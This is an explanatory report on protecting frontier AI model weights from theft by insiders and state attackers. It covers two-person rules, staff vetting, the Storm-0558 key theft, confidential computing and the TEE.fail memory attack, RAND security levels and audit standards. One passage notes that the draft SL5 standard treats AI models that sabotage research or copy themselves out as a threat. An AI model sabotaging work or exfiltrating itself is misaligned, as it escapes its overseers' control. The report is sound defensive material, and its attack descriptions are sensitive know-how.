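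OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. One of the five confirmed that OpenAI has also restricted access to sensitive research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and can lead to breakthroughs.

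The five sources are anonymous and OpenAI has an interest in defending itself, so outsiders can't easily judge how serious the problem was. The complaints are mainly about code and research documents, and a developer can let its researchers discuss ideas freely while keeping the weights behind restricted interfaces. Open discussion still carries a risk, since the ideas may be valuable to a competitor even without the weights.

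### Requiring two people

Multi-party authorization means that a sensitive action needs the approval of at least two people. At SL3, RAND requires it for changes to sensitive code and stresses that nobody should be able to bypass it, for example with a button that forces a change through. The approvals RAND requires for new copies of the weights are another example of multi-party authorization.

Separation of duties, a related measure, divides a task between different roles. The researcher who requests a copy cannot belong to the group that approves copies, and the engineer who writes the interface's code cannot edit the logs.

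Software can enforce these rules, but whoever controls the software may be able to switch them off. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also suggest splitting the secret itself. One common method treats an encryption key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and gives each of five custodians a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, so the company can lose three custodians and still recover it. A single point doesn't narrow down the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. The machine that combines the points is a weak spot because it briefly holds the complete key.

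With 30 people and the same 1 percent chance, the probability that at least two turn in the same year is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ − 30 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 percent

For a group of 30 people, the two-person rule cuts the risk from 26 to 3.6 percent, and the real figure could be lower because the two disloyal people still have to find each other. The rule works best with a small group, since among 200 people the chance that at least two are disloyal is 60 percent. Separating roles reduces the risk further. If 25 of the 30 can only request copies and the other five can only approve them, a theft needs a disloyal person in each group, and the chance of that is about 1.1 percent. However, five approvers may struggle to cover nights and holidays.

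All of this assumes that people act independently and that approvers read what they approve. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time for the 30 people, using invented figures and leaving out the separate roles.

| Assumption | Chance per year that someone gets both approvals |
|---|---|
| Two people turn independently | 3.6% |
| A lone disloyal person has a 20% chance of winning over a colleague | 8.1% |
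| Approvers miss one malicious request in ten, and a lone insider tries ten times | 18% |
| An outsider has a 5% chance of taking over two accounts through one flaw | 8.4% |

**Collusion.** A disloyal employee can recruit a friend, and a foreign intelligence service can approach several people at once. A decision that angers the whole staff, such as mass dismissals, may also turn more than one person. The control catalogue on which Thiergart and colleagues base their draft advises organisations to consider rotating approvers so that the same pair doesn't always work together.

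**Careless approval.** Someone who approves 40 harmless requests a day may stop reading them. In the table, this carelessness removes most of the benefit of requiring a second person's approval. The estimate is pessimistic in one respect, because an alert approver who rejects a malicious request should also report it, so the insider may not get ten attempts. The company can send approvers an occasional fake malicious request to see whether they notice. It should reduce the number of requests too, since routine jobs don't need a human decision every time.

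**Stolen accounts.** An outsider who controls two employees' accounts can request and approve an action without help from a disloyal employee. A single flaw may give access to both accounts, as the Hacktron researchers showed when they got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. At SL4, RAND requires a waiting period, for example at least 24 hours, before a change to the interface's code takes effect. This gives other people time to notice the change and prevents an intruder from putting it into effect overnight. Urgent repairs have to wait too, unless the company allows exceptions, which an intruder could also try to use.

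Waiting for a second approval can be dangerous when the company needs to act fast. It makes sense to require two people to release weights but only one to cut off a suspicious transfer, because a mistaken release may be irreversible, while a mistaken cut-off delays some work.

### What vetting and monitoring can catch

Under RAND's SL3, a company runs background checks on all employees and extensively screens those with access to weights or other sensitive systems every six months. It also trains staff to recognise suspicious behaviour, tells them that it monitors their use of the weights, and has outside testers try to steal the model with an employee's credentials. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee took data and was convicted, people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest. That figure covers only people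 who were caught, so it may overstate how often colleagues notice something.

Thiergart and colleagues sort every position into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and the two highest levels add interviews with the employee and references. People at the third level have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth also have to give notice of travel, and some restrictions at the fifth continue after people leave the company. Repeat screening ranges from every 18 months at the lowest level to every 13 at the highest. RAND's six-month rule at SL3 requires more frequent screening than the draft for SL5, though the draft adds continuous monitoring.

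A private company can't investigate people as a government can, because it has no access to intelligence files and can use only sources that are legally open to it. A planted candidate with a genuine degree and a good record would probably pass most private checks. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and say developers may need government help to protect adequately against the most capable states.

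People also change after a company hires them. Google hired Ding in 2019, and he began copying files about three years later, so even a perfect check at hiring might have found nothing. A rule requiring him to report outside jobs would have given Google grounds to act, but he kept his Chinese ventures secret. Repeated screening can help if it includes public sources, such as company registers and conference programmes.

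Screening will also flag innocent people. Suppose that two of 200 employees are disloyal, and that a check flags 80 percent of disloyal employees and 5 percent of loyal ones. On average, it flags 1.6 disloyal people and 9.9 loyal ones, so about six out of seven people flagged are loyal. A flag justifies asking someone questions or temporarily narrowing their access, but not dismissing them.

Treating Chinese or Saudi employees as suspects because of the two cases above would be unfair to almost all of them. It would also miss people like Montes and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent on RAND's list who spied against his own country. Even a neutral rule about foreign contacts burdens employees with family abroad more than others. A company can reduce the unfairness by basing requirements on the job rather than the person, explaining them before someone accepts the role, and letting people who don't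 want the scrutiny move to roles without direct access.

Monitoring also affects privacy. According to the control catalogue, personnel records can be especially useful because ongoing conflicts with colleagues or signs of resentment sometimes precede insider crimes. The catalogue also warns that using them could raise significant privacy concerns, and it calls for lawyers to take part. Closely monitoring machines that hold weights is easier to justify than closely monitoring private messages or medical information, and it is more likely to reveal the theft itself.

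Companies should be especially careful about treating discontent as a warning sign. A monitoring program might have classed the OpenAI employees who complained about security for years as resentful, yet they were pointing out risks the company needed to know about. Complaints about security or safety should therefore go to people outside the insider-threat team and not count towards an employee's risk rating. If the company suspends someone's access, a person who did not make that decision should hear their side and review the suspension quickly.

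## Where state-level attackers get past cloud controls

Permissions, encryption key rules and logging settings protect the weights only while the provider's systems work as designed. Cloud checklists are based on the assumption that they do, but a capable state can attack the systems themselves, for example by forging an employee's credentials instead of recruiting the employee.

| What a checklist takes for granted | How a state can break it | Why a scan shows nothing |
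|---|---|---|
| Only the provider's identity system can issue credentials | Steal the key that signs them | The customer's settings are still correct |
| The software has no flaws unknown to its maker | Find or buy such flaws and save them for important targets | The latest version is installed |
| The hardware is as the manufacturer designed it | Alter a chip or its built-in software in the factory or in transit | The inventory lists the right model |
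| Nobody unauthorised reaches the machines | Send someone in, or recruit a technician | Cloud settings don't record who is standing at the server |

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, as well as 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US body with members from government and industry, describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese state.

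When someone signs in to an online mailbox, Microsoft's identity system issues a token that identifies the person, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Storm-0558 obtained one of these signing keys, so it could create valid tokens in other people's names without knowing their passwords.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key, which dated from 2016, in March 2021. But it replaced keys of this type by hand, and stopped in 2021 after the procedure led to a major outage. It had no alarm for old keys that were still active. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but the mail service accepted it for business accounts too, because Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one shared list without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart.

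The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had written its own alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual mailbox access. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which the British victims did not have. US investigators who re-enacted the attack concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in that log. So customers can sometimes detect forged credentials, even though they can't prevent them.

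Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key. In September 2023, it published the one it called most probable, that the key had been in a memory snapshot from a crashed program. It later found no snapshot containing the key, but corrected the statement only in March 2024. When the review ended that month, the company still didn't know how or when the key had been stolen.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. The case is good evidence that a state will look for weaknesses in a provider's identity system, but weaker evidence that a state can defeat a well-run one. The intruders used the key to read email, but the security company Wiz found that the key could also sign tokens for many other types of application.

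An attacker who forged such a token for the cloud that holds the 2-terabyte model could get past most of the checks on a researcher's request. The developer can ask the provider how it stores and replaces its signing keys, and can write its own alerts for reads of the weights. Keeping the master key outside the cloud also helps, but only if the outside key service identifies callers itself instead of trusting the provider's tokens.

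### Unknown flaws and altered hardware

Installing updates quickly doesn't protect against zero-days. RAND's experts gave both state-level attacker classes the top score for these. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a leading AI developer can have up to billions of lines of code. If only one line in ten million contained an exploitable flaw, a billion lines would contain 100 such flaws.

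Customers often can't judge the risk from flaws in the cloud itself. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that providers don't always disclose a flaw if customers don't need to do anything to fix it. A developer may therefore never learn that its storage was vulnerable.

The network cards, switches and accelerators in a training cluster also run built-in software called firmware, and most servers have a separate management chip that lets administrators restart or repair them remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a compromise of this management layer can spread across a whole cluster. It recommends isolating the management network and treating it as one of the most sensitive systems in the data centre. It also notes that few companies make the key AI hardware, which limits how much security a buyer can demand.

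Thiergart and colleagues note that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They call for inspecting critical components with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. A developer that rents its machines usually cannot take them apart, so it has to rely on the provider's inspections.

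### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the company that runs the machine. For the 2-terabyte model, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a key that the provider does not have, and stores the encrypted files in the cloud.
2. A rented server starts a protected environment, known as a trusted execution environment. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads.
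3. The processor signs the hash with a secret key protected inside the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The developer's key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash is on a list of approved software.
5. If both checks succeed, the key service sends the decryption key in a form that only this environment can open.
6. The server decrypts the weights inside the environment. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to main memory, so an administrator who copies that memory gets unreadable data.
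7. The accelerator proves its own identity and software in a similar way, and the processor sends it the weights over an encrypted link.
8. The accelerator keeps the weights in its own memory and begins to answer requests.

This means the developer no longer has to trust the provider's administrators with the weights, but it still has to trust the chip makers and the approved software. It also has to control who can change its list of approved programs, because anyone who can add to the list can approve a program that sends the weights out.

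Confidential computing does not encrypt the accelerator's memory. Access rules keep other programs from reading it, but Jain and colleagues warn that someone who can attach instruments to the hardware may still be able to. They estimate that confidential computing slows workloads by about 10 to 20 percent. The largest protected unit they identify is a single rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and traffic between racks is not protected. If even one of the machines sharing the work is unprotected, the protection fails.

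### Physical attacks for under $1,000

In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access could defeat the encryption of main memory. For their attack, *TEE.fail*, they placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. According to SC Media, the Intel and AMD chips encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same location always looks the same when encrypted. The researchers could work out secret keys from these patterns.

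The equipment for the TEE.fail attack cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier research had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory. It came weeks after Battering RAM and WireTap, two similar attacks that also required physical access but targeted the older DDR4.

In some cases, the stolen secrets included the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. SecurityWeek reports that this also undermines Nvidia's protection for accelerators. The developer's key service might then send the decryption key to the attacker. In principle, the attacker could extract an attestation key from a machine they had bought. The developer should therefore accept attestations only from individual chips it has registered, not from every genuine chip of the right type.

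SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix. Thiergart and colleagues confirm that commercial makers don't design their protections to stop physical attacks, so the customer or the cloud provider has to guard the machines.

An amateur could afford the equipment, but reaching the right server is harder. RAND's experts thought attackers below OC4 would probably fail to get past physical access controls, although a technician who works in the data centre wouldn't have to. Confidential computing is therefore still useful against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but a developer worried about state attackers also needs guarded buildings.

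### Scattering the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues propose a program, CloakLM, as a partial remedy for the unencrypted accelerator memory. Serving software normally loads a model in order into large, unbroken stretches of memory, so a thief who captures the raw contents can piece the model together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters them across the memory in 2-megabyte pages, and can rearrange those pages from time to time. It also fills idle capacity on the link between processor and accelerator with harmless traffic, which slows anyone copying data over it.

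They tested the program on models of 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. Without it, they reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model from captured memory in about eight hours, but with it they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. Rearranging the memory pages took up to three seconds and did not slow the models' responses.

The number of possible orders explains the result. Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in:

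32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways

That number matters only if a thief tries arrangements blindly. If neighbouring pages share recognisable patterns, he could compare pages in pairs, and there are only 992 ordered pairs. Jain and colleagues simulated one of the two attacks in their evaluation because it requires special equipment. They describe the aim as making theft harder, not keeping the weights secret. The method does not work against an intruder who controls the server's operating system.

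### Hardware built to hold weights

A more ambitious idea is to keep the weights in a sealed, tamper-resistant module, much as a hardware security module keeps keys. Scale makes this difficult, because a key module protects only 32 bytes and can do the necessary arithmetic itself, while a weight module would have to protect terabytes and either contain the accelerators or pass readable weights to them.

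The accelerator is the natural place for such protection. The requirements in Thiergart and colleagues' draft amount to an accelerator that protects its own weights, with its own protected keys, no access from the server it is plugged into, encrypted links to other accelerators, and possibly a way to erase its data if someone tries to open it. Current products don't meet these requirements. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depends on a protected environment on the server's processor, the part that TEE.fail broke. Chip makers take years to develop new security features, so AI developers have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

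For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof weight module eighth among the areas where progress matters most. None of the six areas they considered most cost-effective is a hardware project. The ranking shows what experts want built and is not evidence that a tamper-proof module would work.

### Independent layers at SL4 and SL5

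Since any single protection may fail, RAND calls for four independent layers of security around the weights at SL4 and eight at SL5. These layers are in addition to the hardware limits on outgoing data that begin at SL4 and the isolated network at SL5.

The word "independent" matters a great deal. Suppose that each layer has a 10 percent chance of failing against a particular operation. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four layers fail is:

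0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent

For eight layers, it is one in 100 million. Now suppose that the layers are permission to read the bucket, permission to use the key, a restricted interface and a second person's approval. All four identify people through the same identity system. An intruder who can forge its tokens can pose as the researcher, the key administrator and the approver. If *q* is the chance that the intruder can do this, *p* the chance that a single layer fails for another reason, and *n* the number of layers, the chance of losing the weights is:

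q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

| Layers | Chance of losing the weights if q = 2% and p = 10% |
|---|---|
| Four, all using one identity system | 2.01% |
| Eight, all using one identity system | 2.00% |
| Four, of which two do not use it | 0.03% |

Doubling the number of layers hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the identity system. Replacing two of the original four layers, for example with a physical cap on outgoing data and a guarded building without outside connections, makes the theft about 67 times less likely. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a shared system is more likely to fail than all the separate layers are to fail at once.

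Besides an identity system, layers may share a single team that administers them all, or a single supplier whose chip is in every device. Thiergart and colleagues' draft therefore requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on every link between sites. The control catalogue behind the draft warns that more varied technology also adds complexity, which can lead to configuration mistakes. A practical test is to name one failure at a time, such as "someone can forge our cloud provider's tokens", and count the layers that would still work.

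### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their standard in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded a year earlier. The acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, although acknowledgement does not imply endorsement. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and hardware. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

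Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, meaning a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Their main case is a company close to fully automating AI research with its own models. At that stage, they expect more of a model's value to come from its work inside the company than from customers. They also consider AI models that sabotage research or copy themselves out to be a threat, but leave specific measures against them to later versions.

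The draft divides the company's systems into nested zones.

| Zone | What it contains | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Customers, suppliers, data from the internet | No network connection to the inside; incoming data waits in a separate area for screening |
| SL5 network | Researchers' machines, less capable models, experiments run by AI | Air-gapped, with encrypted links between the company's own sites; experiments run in confined environments |
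| Weight enclave | The protected weights and every program that works on them directly | One building; approved and signed programs only; a physical limit on outgoing data; no network link to another enclave |

All SL5 network hardware, including researchers' terminals, has to be in rooms modelled on those where US agencies handle intelligence secrets. The rooms can't have windows or wireless devices. Shielding blocks electronic signals that could reveal secrets, and filtered power prevents anyone from reading secrets from the power line. Staff enter through two interlocking doors, and at least two people with the highest clearance have to be present at all times.

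#### The bandwidth cap

The limit on outgoing data is the last barrier if every other defence fails and nobody notices. Researchers can stay under the limit by processing results inside the enclave before sending them out. For instance, a model that reasons step by step may write 10,000 tokens of working for a 500-token answer, so sending out only the answer cuts the traffic by 95 percent. A very capable model could also send out only the plan for an experiment and leave a less capable model outside the enclave to write the code. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives under physical guard.

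A cap does not stop a server from misusing permitted operations inside the enclave. Calculations that are harmless individually can together extract confidential data, much as harmless permissions can combine to give access to the weights. The draft suggests that chips could check that operations run in an approved order, or that developers could group operations into larger blocks and test each block for leaks. Nobody yet knows whether either approach is practical for training and research.

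#### Open questions

Thiergart and colleagues are frank about what they could not settle. Their main questions are whether:

- private vetting is good enough without government help
- anyone can reliably detect outside data that attackers have designed to corrupt a model
- encryption can protect long-distance links well enough against the most capable states

They also leave open how low the bandwidth cap should be, whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, and how much a company's certification of its own buildings is worth. The bandwidth question matters especially because the removal-time formula gives a maximum rate only after someone chooses how long a theft should take.

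### What isolation costs

#### Training in several places

Large developers may want to train one model in several data centres because no single site has enough power or chips. The sites then have to exchange updates frequently. Suppose that two sites exchange 2 terabytes every minute:

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 267 gigabits per second

A connection that fast could carry the whole model out in a minute, so no useful cap can allow it. Under the draft, the sites have to send drives instead. If a courier makes one trip a day, the sites exchange updates once a day instead of 1,440 times. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by drive as a speculative option for one kind of training, but concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rule.

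A developer could avoid the problem by putting all its training chips in one very large building. But it would then depend on one site's power supply, and an attacker who wanted to sabotage the training would need to attack only that site. If researchers found that encrypted long-distance links were safe enough, the rule could be relaxed, so their findings could have large financial consequences.

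#### Serving the public

The SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, so a model that answers customers over the internet has to run somewhere else. If the same model is also kept on the SL5 network, there is a copy of its weights somewhere less secure, and a state would try to steal that copy.

The developer can keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one. This suits the company that Thiergart and colleagues describe, which earns most from automated research, but it would be much harder for a company that pays for its computing with income from its best model. For that company, SL5 may make sense for a few months between the end of training and release, or for a model it considers too dangerous to sell.

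### The case for government help

Nevo, who led the RAND study that defined SL5, argues that companies will not invest enough in security on their own because they bear only part of the harm from a theft or hidden sabotage. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that do not. As evidence, Nevo cites 2025 policies in which Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for some models that could help cause mass casualties and OpenAI committed to no specific measures.

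Governments control some of what SL5 requires. The United States restricts its strongest network encryption devices to government bodies and their contractors, and keeps some anti-tamper technology secret. Its agencies also know the most about how foreign states attack. Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA run realistic quarterly attack exercises against important AI systems, using unknown software flaws and physical break-ins. Commercial testers cannot do this at the same level.

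He also says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a state's top-priority operation. He would begin with small government pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. These could be emergency shelters for a model whose dangerous abilities are discovered only after training. Full-scale centres would follow, which the government would own and run with private partners. They would cost tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, Anthropic alone plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing power.

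One risk is that a government that owns the building and vets the staff gains influence over who may use the model and for what. Taxpayers would also pay part of the cost of protecting private companies' property. Government security is also imperfect. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen both spied from inside US agencies for years.

Nevo's smaller proposals avoid most of these problems. Exercises, shared warnings about attackers and access to protective technology would help a developer at SL3 or SL4 too, and the government could end these measures at any time. They seem a better place to start than a government data centre, although the pilot sites would have to start early if the government ever wanted a full-scale one.

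### Is SL5 attainable, and is it worth the price?

Some of the experts RAND interviewed believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The draft's open questions partly support that view. If nobody can reliably screen incoming data, an attacker may be able to influence a model inside the enclave, and if private vetting is inadequate, an insider may be working for the attacker. But an air gap, a slow outbound connection and guarded rooms would each make the operation harder. Delaying a theft by a year may be enough if freely available models catch up in that time.

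The argument that SL5 is too expensive also depends on time. If a model is out of date within a year and competitors can learn the underlying ideas from papers or former employees, paying whatever it takes to protect the weights makes little sense. This is persuasive for a model whose main value is commercial, but less so for one that could speed up AI research, since a rival that stole it could immediately use it to build a better model.

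Deterrence might be cheaper. The experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, above every technical measure. Deterrence only works if the victim is likely to discover the theft and identify the thief, and Microsoft's experience suggests that neither is certain. Exposure has also not deterred Storm-0558, which has been active since about 2000 and which investigators connect with attacks on Google in 2009 and on the security company RSA in 2011.

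Thiergart and Nevo both argue for making SL5 possible without committing anyone to use it. The preparations cost money and some could go to waste, but a developer cannot add shielding, guarded links and new chips to an ordinary data centre in a few months. It can start with cheaper steps that are useful at any security level, such as a physical cap on its research cluster, a key service with its own identity system and a small isolated site for unreleased models.

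Even supporters doubt that the full standard will be ready in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that without a change of course, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The draft standard notes that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, the earliest date in the Task Force's target. A developer that automates research before reaching SL5 would have to run the model at a lower security level or wait.

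## Control standards, audits and legal duties

Customers and regulators can't inspect a developer's storage account themselves, so they rely on certificates, auditors' reports and the developer's published policies to judge which security level it has reached. Each of these covers particular systems, which may not include the ones that hold the weights.

### What the common standards cover

| Standard | What it covers | Who checks |
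|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | One service, as the company describes it. A Type 1 report judges the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report judges whether they worked over several months | An independent accounting firm |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How a company manages information security, within a scope it chooses | A certification body, with yearly visits during a three-year certificate |
| FedRAMP | One cloud service that US federal agencies want to use | An outside assessor, then the government |
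| NIST SP 800-171 | Contractors' systems that hold sensitive but unclassified government information | The contractor or an outside assessor, depending on the contract |
| NIST SP 800-53 | A catalogue of more than 1,000 controls and additions to them, from which organisations select | Nobody by itself; other programmes, including FedRAMP, check controls taken from it |
| AI Controls Matrix | Controls for AI systems, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | The company or an independent assessor |

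None of these was built around the theft of a frontier model. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models, and concluded that the standards were not designed for AI training. It still considered many of their controls essential, but found that the standards don't sufficiently cover access to the systems that store checkpoints. Standards tend to treat a checkpoint as a backup, although it is also a portable copy of the model.

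The AI Controls Matrix comes closer because it has separate guidance for companies that develop models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* advises an independent assessment at least once a year and after any significant change. It also tells companies to verify that the assessors are qualified and independent, and to fit the assessment to the company's role in the supply chain. The companion *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* explains how auditors should assess the evidence. A yearly assessment can show how a company manages access, but it will probably miss a bucket that an engineer opens for two hours.

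### When a valid certificate leaves out the weights

Suppose a developer has 40 complete copies of the 2-terabyte model. Thirty are on inference servers that answer business customers, and ten are in research accounts. The developer orders a SOC 2 report on its customer service. The auditors test the service for nine months, find no failures and issue a clean report.

The report is accurate, but it doesn't cover the ten research copies. If an engineer lets every program in a research account read the buckets there, the report doesn't change. The auditors had no reason to check those copies, because business customers mainly want to know whether their own data is safe.

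A company can also narrow the scope of a SOC 2 report by leaving out four of the five sets of criteria, since only the one for security is compulsory. It can exclude the cloud provider's work too and refer readers to the provider's own report, which covers the provider's buildings and hardware but not the developer's bucket rules. FedRAMP applies to the service inside an agreed boundary, and SP 800-171 applies to model weights only if they count as protected government information.

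Assessors can also leave out individual controls. The *AAIRAF Assessor Checklist v5.3* (2025), from the contractor MTSI, is used for AI security reviews and lets the assessor mark a control "not applicable" but requires a justification. Those justifications are worth reading first, because a wrongly excluded control will not appear among the failures.

A reader can test the audit's scope by asking how many complete copies of the weights exist and how many of them the auditors examined. In the example, 40 copies exist and the auditors examined 30. A developer that can't say how many copies exist lacks the inventory that its other protections depend on.

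### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is adapting its control catalogue, SP 800-53, to AI through overlays. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue, changes them where necessary and adds guidance for a particular technology. It can also set values the catalogue leaves open, such as how often a company must review access.

NIST planned to write its AI overlays one use case at a time and to publish the first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The project was still growing in July 2026, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST describes them as a starting point.

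A separate NIST draft on AI data centre security, SP 800-239, sets out a reference design and analyses where existing protections fall short in access, management, computing and storage. The comment period ended on 25 September 2026. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that the draft divides responsibility among data centre operators, their tenants and the owners of the models, but puts more emphasis on the operators.

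The drafts are advisory, but contracts could make them binding. Mondaq notes that NIST publications often end up in contracts, as SP 800-53 did when federal procurement rules and FedRAMP began to require it. A US agency that buys access to a model could one day require the seller to follow the overlay or the data centre guidance.

### RAND's 262 controls for SL3

In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still called for standards that state what each security level concretely requires and how an organisation can verify that it complies. A month later, RAND published such a standard for one level, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026). It lists 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53 and intended to protect against organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, two more than the 29 it scored as open to this class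 of attacker in 2024.

The number of controls is a poor measure of how strict a standard is. NIST's selection for federal systems of moderate importance has 287 controls, 25 more than RAND's, but NIST chose them for ordinary government systems, where someone who reads one file rarely obtains the whole value of the organisation. One rule that stops researchers from copying weights may protect a model better than 25 general rules about paperwork and visitors.

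RAND designed the 262 controls so that a company can introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. That averages about ten controls a week over six months or five a week over a year, but some controls take much longer than others. A company can write a policy in a day but may need months to move researchers to a restricted interface.

Like scanner scores, the share of controls completed is weak evidence of whether the weights are safe. The company should therefore start with the inventory of copies and the controls that close paths to those copies, even if these take longer.

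The draft SL5 standard also builds on SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues chose the catalogue because high-security organisations already use it, and because an overlay shows only what is new or different. A developer can therefore keep the same control numbers and reuse much of the same evidence as it moves from SL3 towards SL5. However, RAND's document is a programme that a company can complete in about a year, while the SL5 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also needs many other controls.

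Someone also has to check whether a company meets a published standard. Accounting firms issue SOC 2 reports and certification bodies award ISO certificates, but RAND is a research organisation and doesn't certify companies. When a developer says that it "meets SL3", it therefore matters who reached that conclusion and how.

### One storage control, from requirement to test

In their guide for RAND, Hodgson and colleagues tell developers, for example, to encrypt model weights and let only authorised staff have access (control MW.ACA-1). This control is in the general guide, not the SL3 list, but any standard for weights needs something like it. SP 800-53 covers the same subject in several controls, including SC-28 on stored information, SC-12 on encryption keys and AC-6 on least privilege.

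As written, the control is too vague to test. A developer could satisfy it with the cloud provider's default encryption and a list of 500 "authorised" readers. The developer has to turn it into a precise rule, decide what would prove compliance, and test whether the rule can be bypassed.

| Step | For the 2-terabyte model |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Encrypt the weights and restrict access to authorised staff |
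| Precise rule | A developer-managed master key in a separate account protects every weight file, and only identities on an approved list can both read and decrypt |
| Implementation | A bucket rule, a key rule and an explicit denial for everyone else |
| Evidence | The live rules, the approved list with the name of each approver, and 90 days of entries from the key log |
| Test | Try to read a dummy file in the same bucket from an approved role, an unapproved role, and a role that may read the bucket but not use the key |
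| Expected result | The first attempt succeeds, the other two fail, and both failures appear in the log |

The auditor should retrieve the live rules personally, because a screenshot from the storage team might show a different bucket, or the right bucket when its rules were stricter. The test should include the approved role so that the auditor doesn't mistake a broken connection, which would make all three attempts fail, for good security.

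Passing these tests doesn't prove that the approved list is sensible. The auditor should ask why each identity is on it, and compare the list with a graph of permissions to find anyone who can reach the weights indirectly.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) rates the encryption of weights on a scale from 0 to 3. Unencrypted weights score 0, improvised encryption scores 1, and encryption in storage alone scores 2. A score of 3 requires end-to-end encryption with keys held in hardware security modules. The scale rightly gives default bucket encryption less than full marks. But a company could score 3 while giving 500 people permanent read access, and a thief who took over one of their accounts would still receive readable files. The encryption score is therefore useful only alongside a score for access control.

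### Documents, samples, continuous checks and attempted theft

Auditors can check the same control with very different amounts of effort.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Whether the company has a suitable rule and someone responsible for it | Whether anyone follows the rule |
| Sampling | Whether selected cases followed the rule | Rare exceptions outside the sample |
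| Continuous evidence | Whether every visible setting follows the rule, day by day | Copies and actions outside the connected systems |
| Attempted theft by a hired team | Whether these testers could get a dummy model out | Routes that they didn't find or that their contract ruled out |

MTSI's checklist accepts policies, configuration files, interview notes, test results, logs and screenshots as evidence, but these differ greatly in strength. A policy that requires two approvals shows what the company intends, while a log of a refused request shows that the system enforced the rule at least once.

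*The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, an Oxford report, attributes the risk that remains after a company adopts a control to weaknesses in the control itself and to the way the company implements it. A document review can reveal weaknesses in the control, such as a password rule that does not protect against stolen sessions, but someone has to inspect a server to discover that the rule is switched off there.

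#### How much a sample misses

Auditors often draw a sample of 25. Suppose a developer has granted access 500 times across the company, and 2 percent of the grants are improper, such as one that nobody removed after an employee changed jobs. The chance that a random sample contains none of the improper grants is about:

0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60, or 60 percent

The auditor would therefore find nothing in three out of five audits, even though ten improper grants exist. Larger samples help, but they still often miss rare faults.

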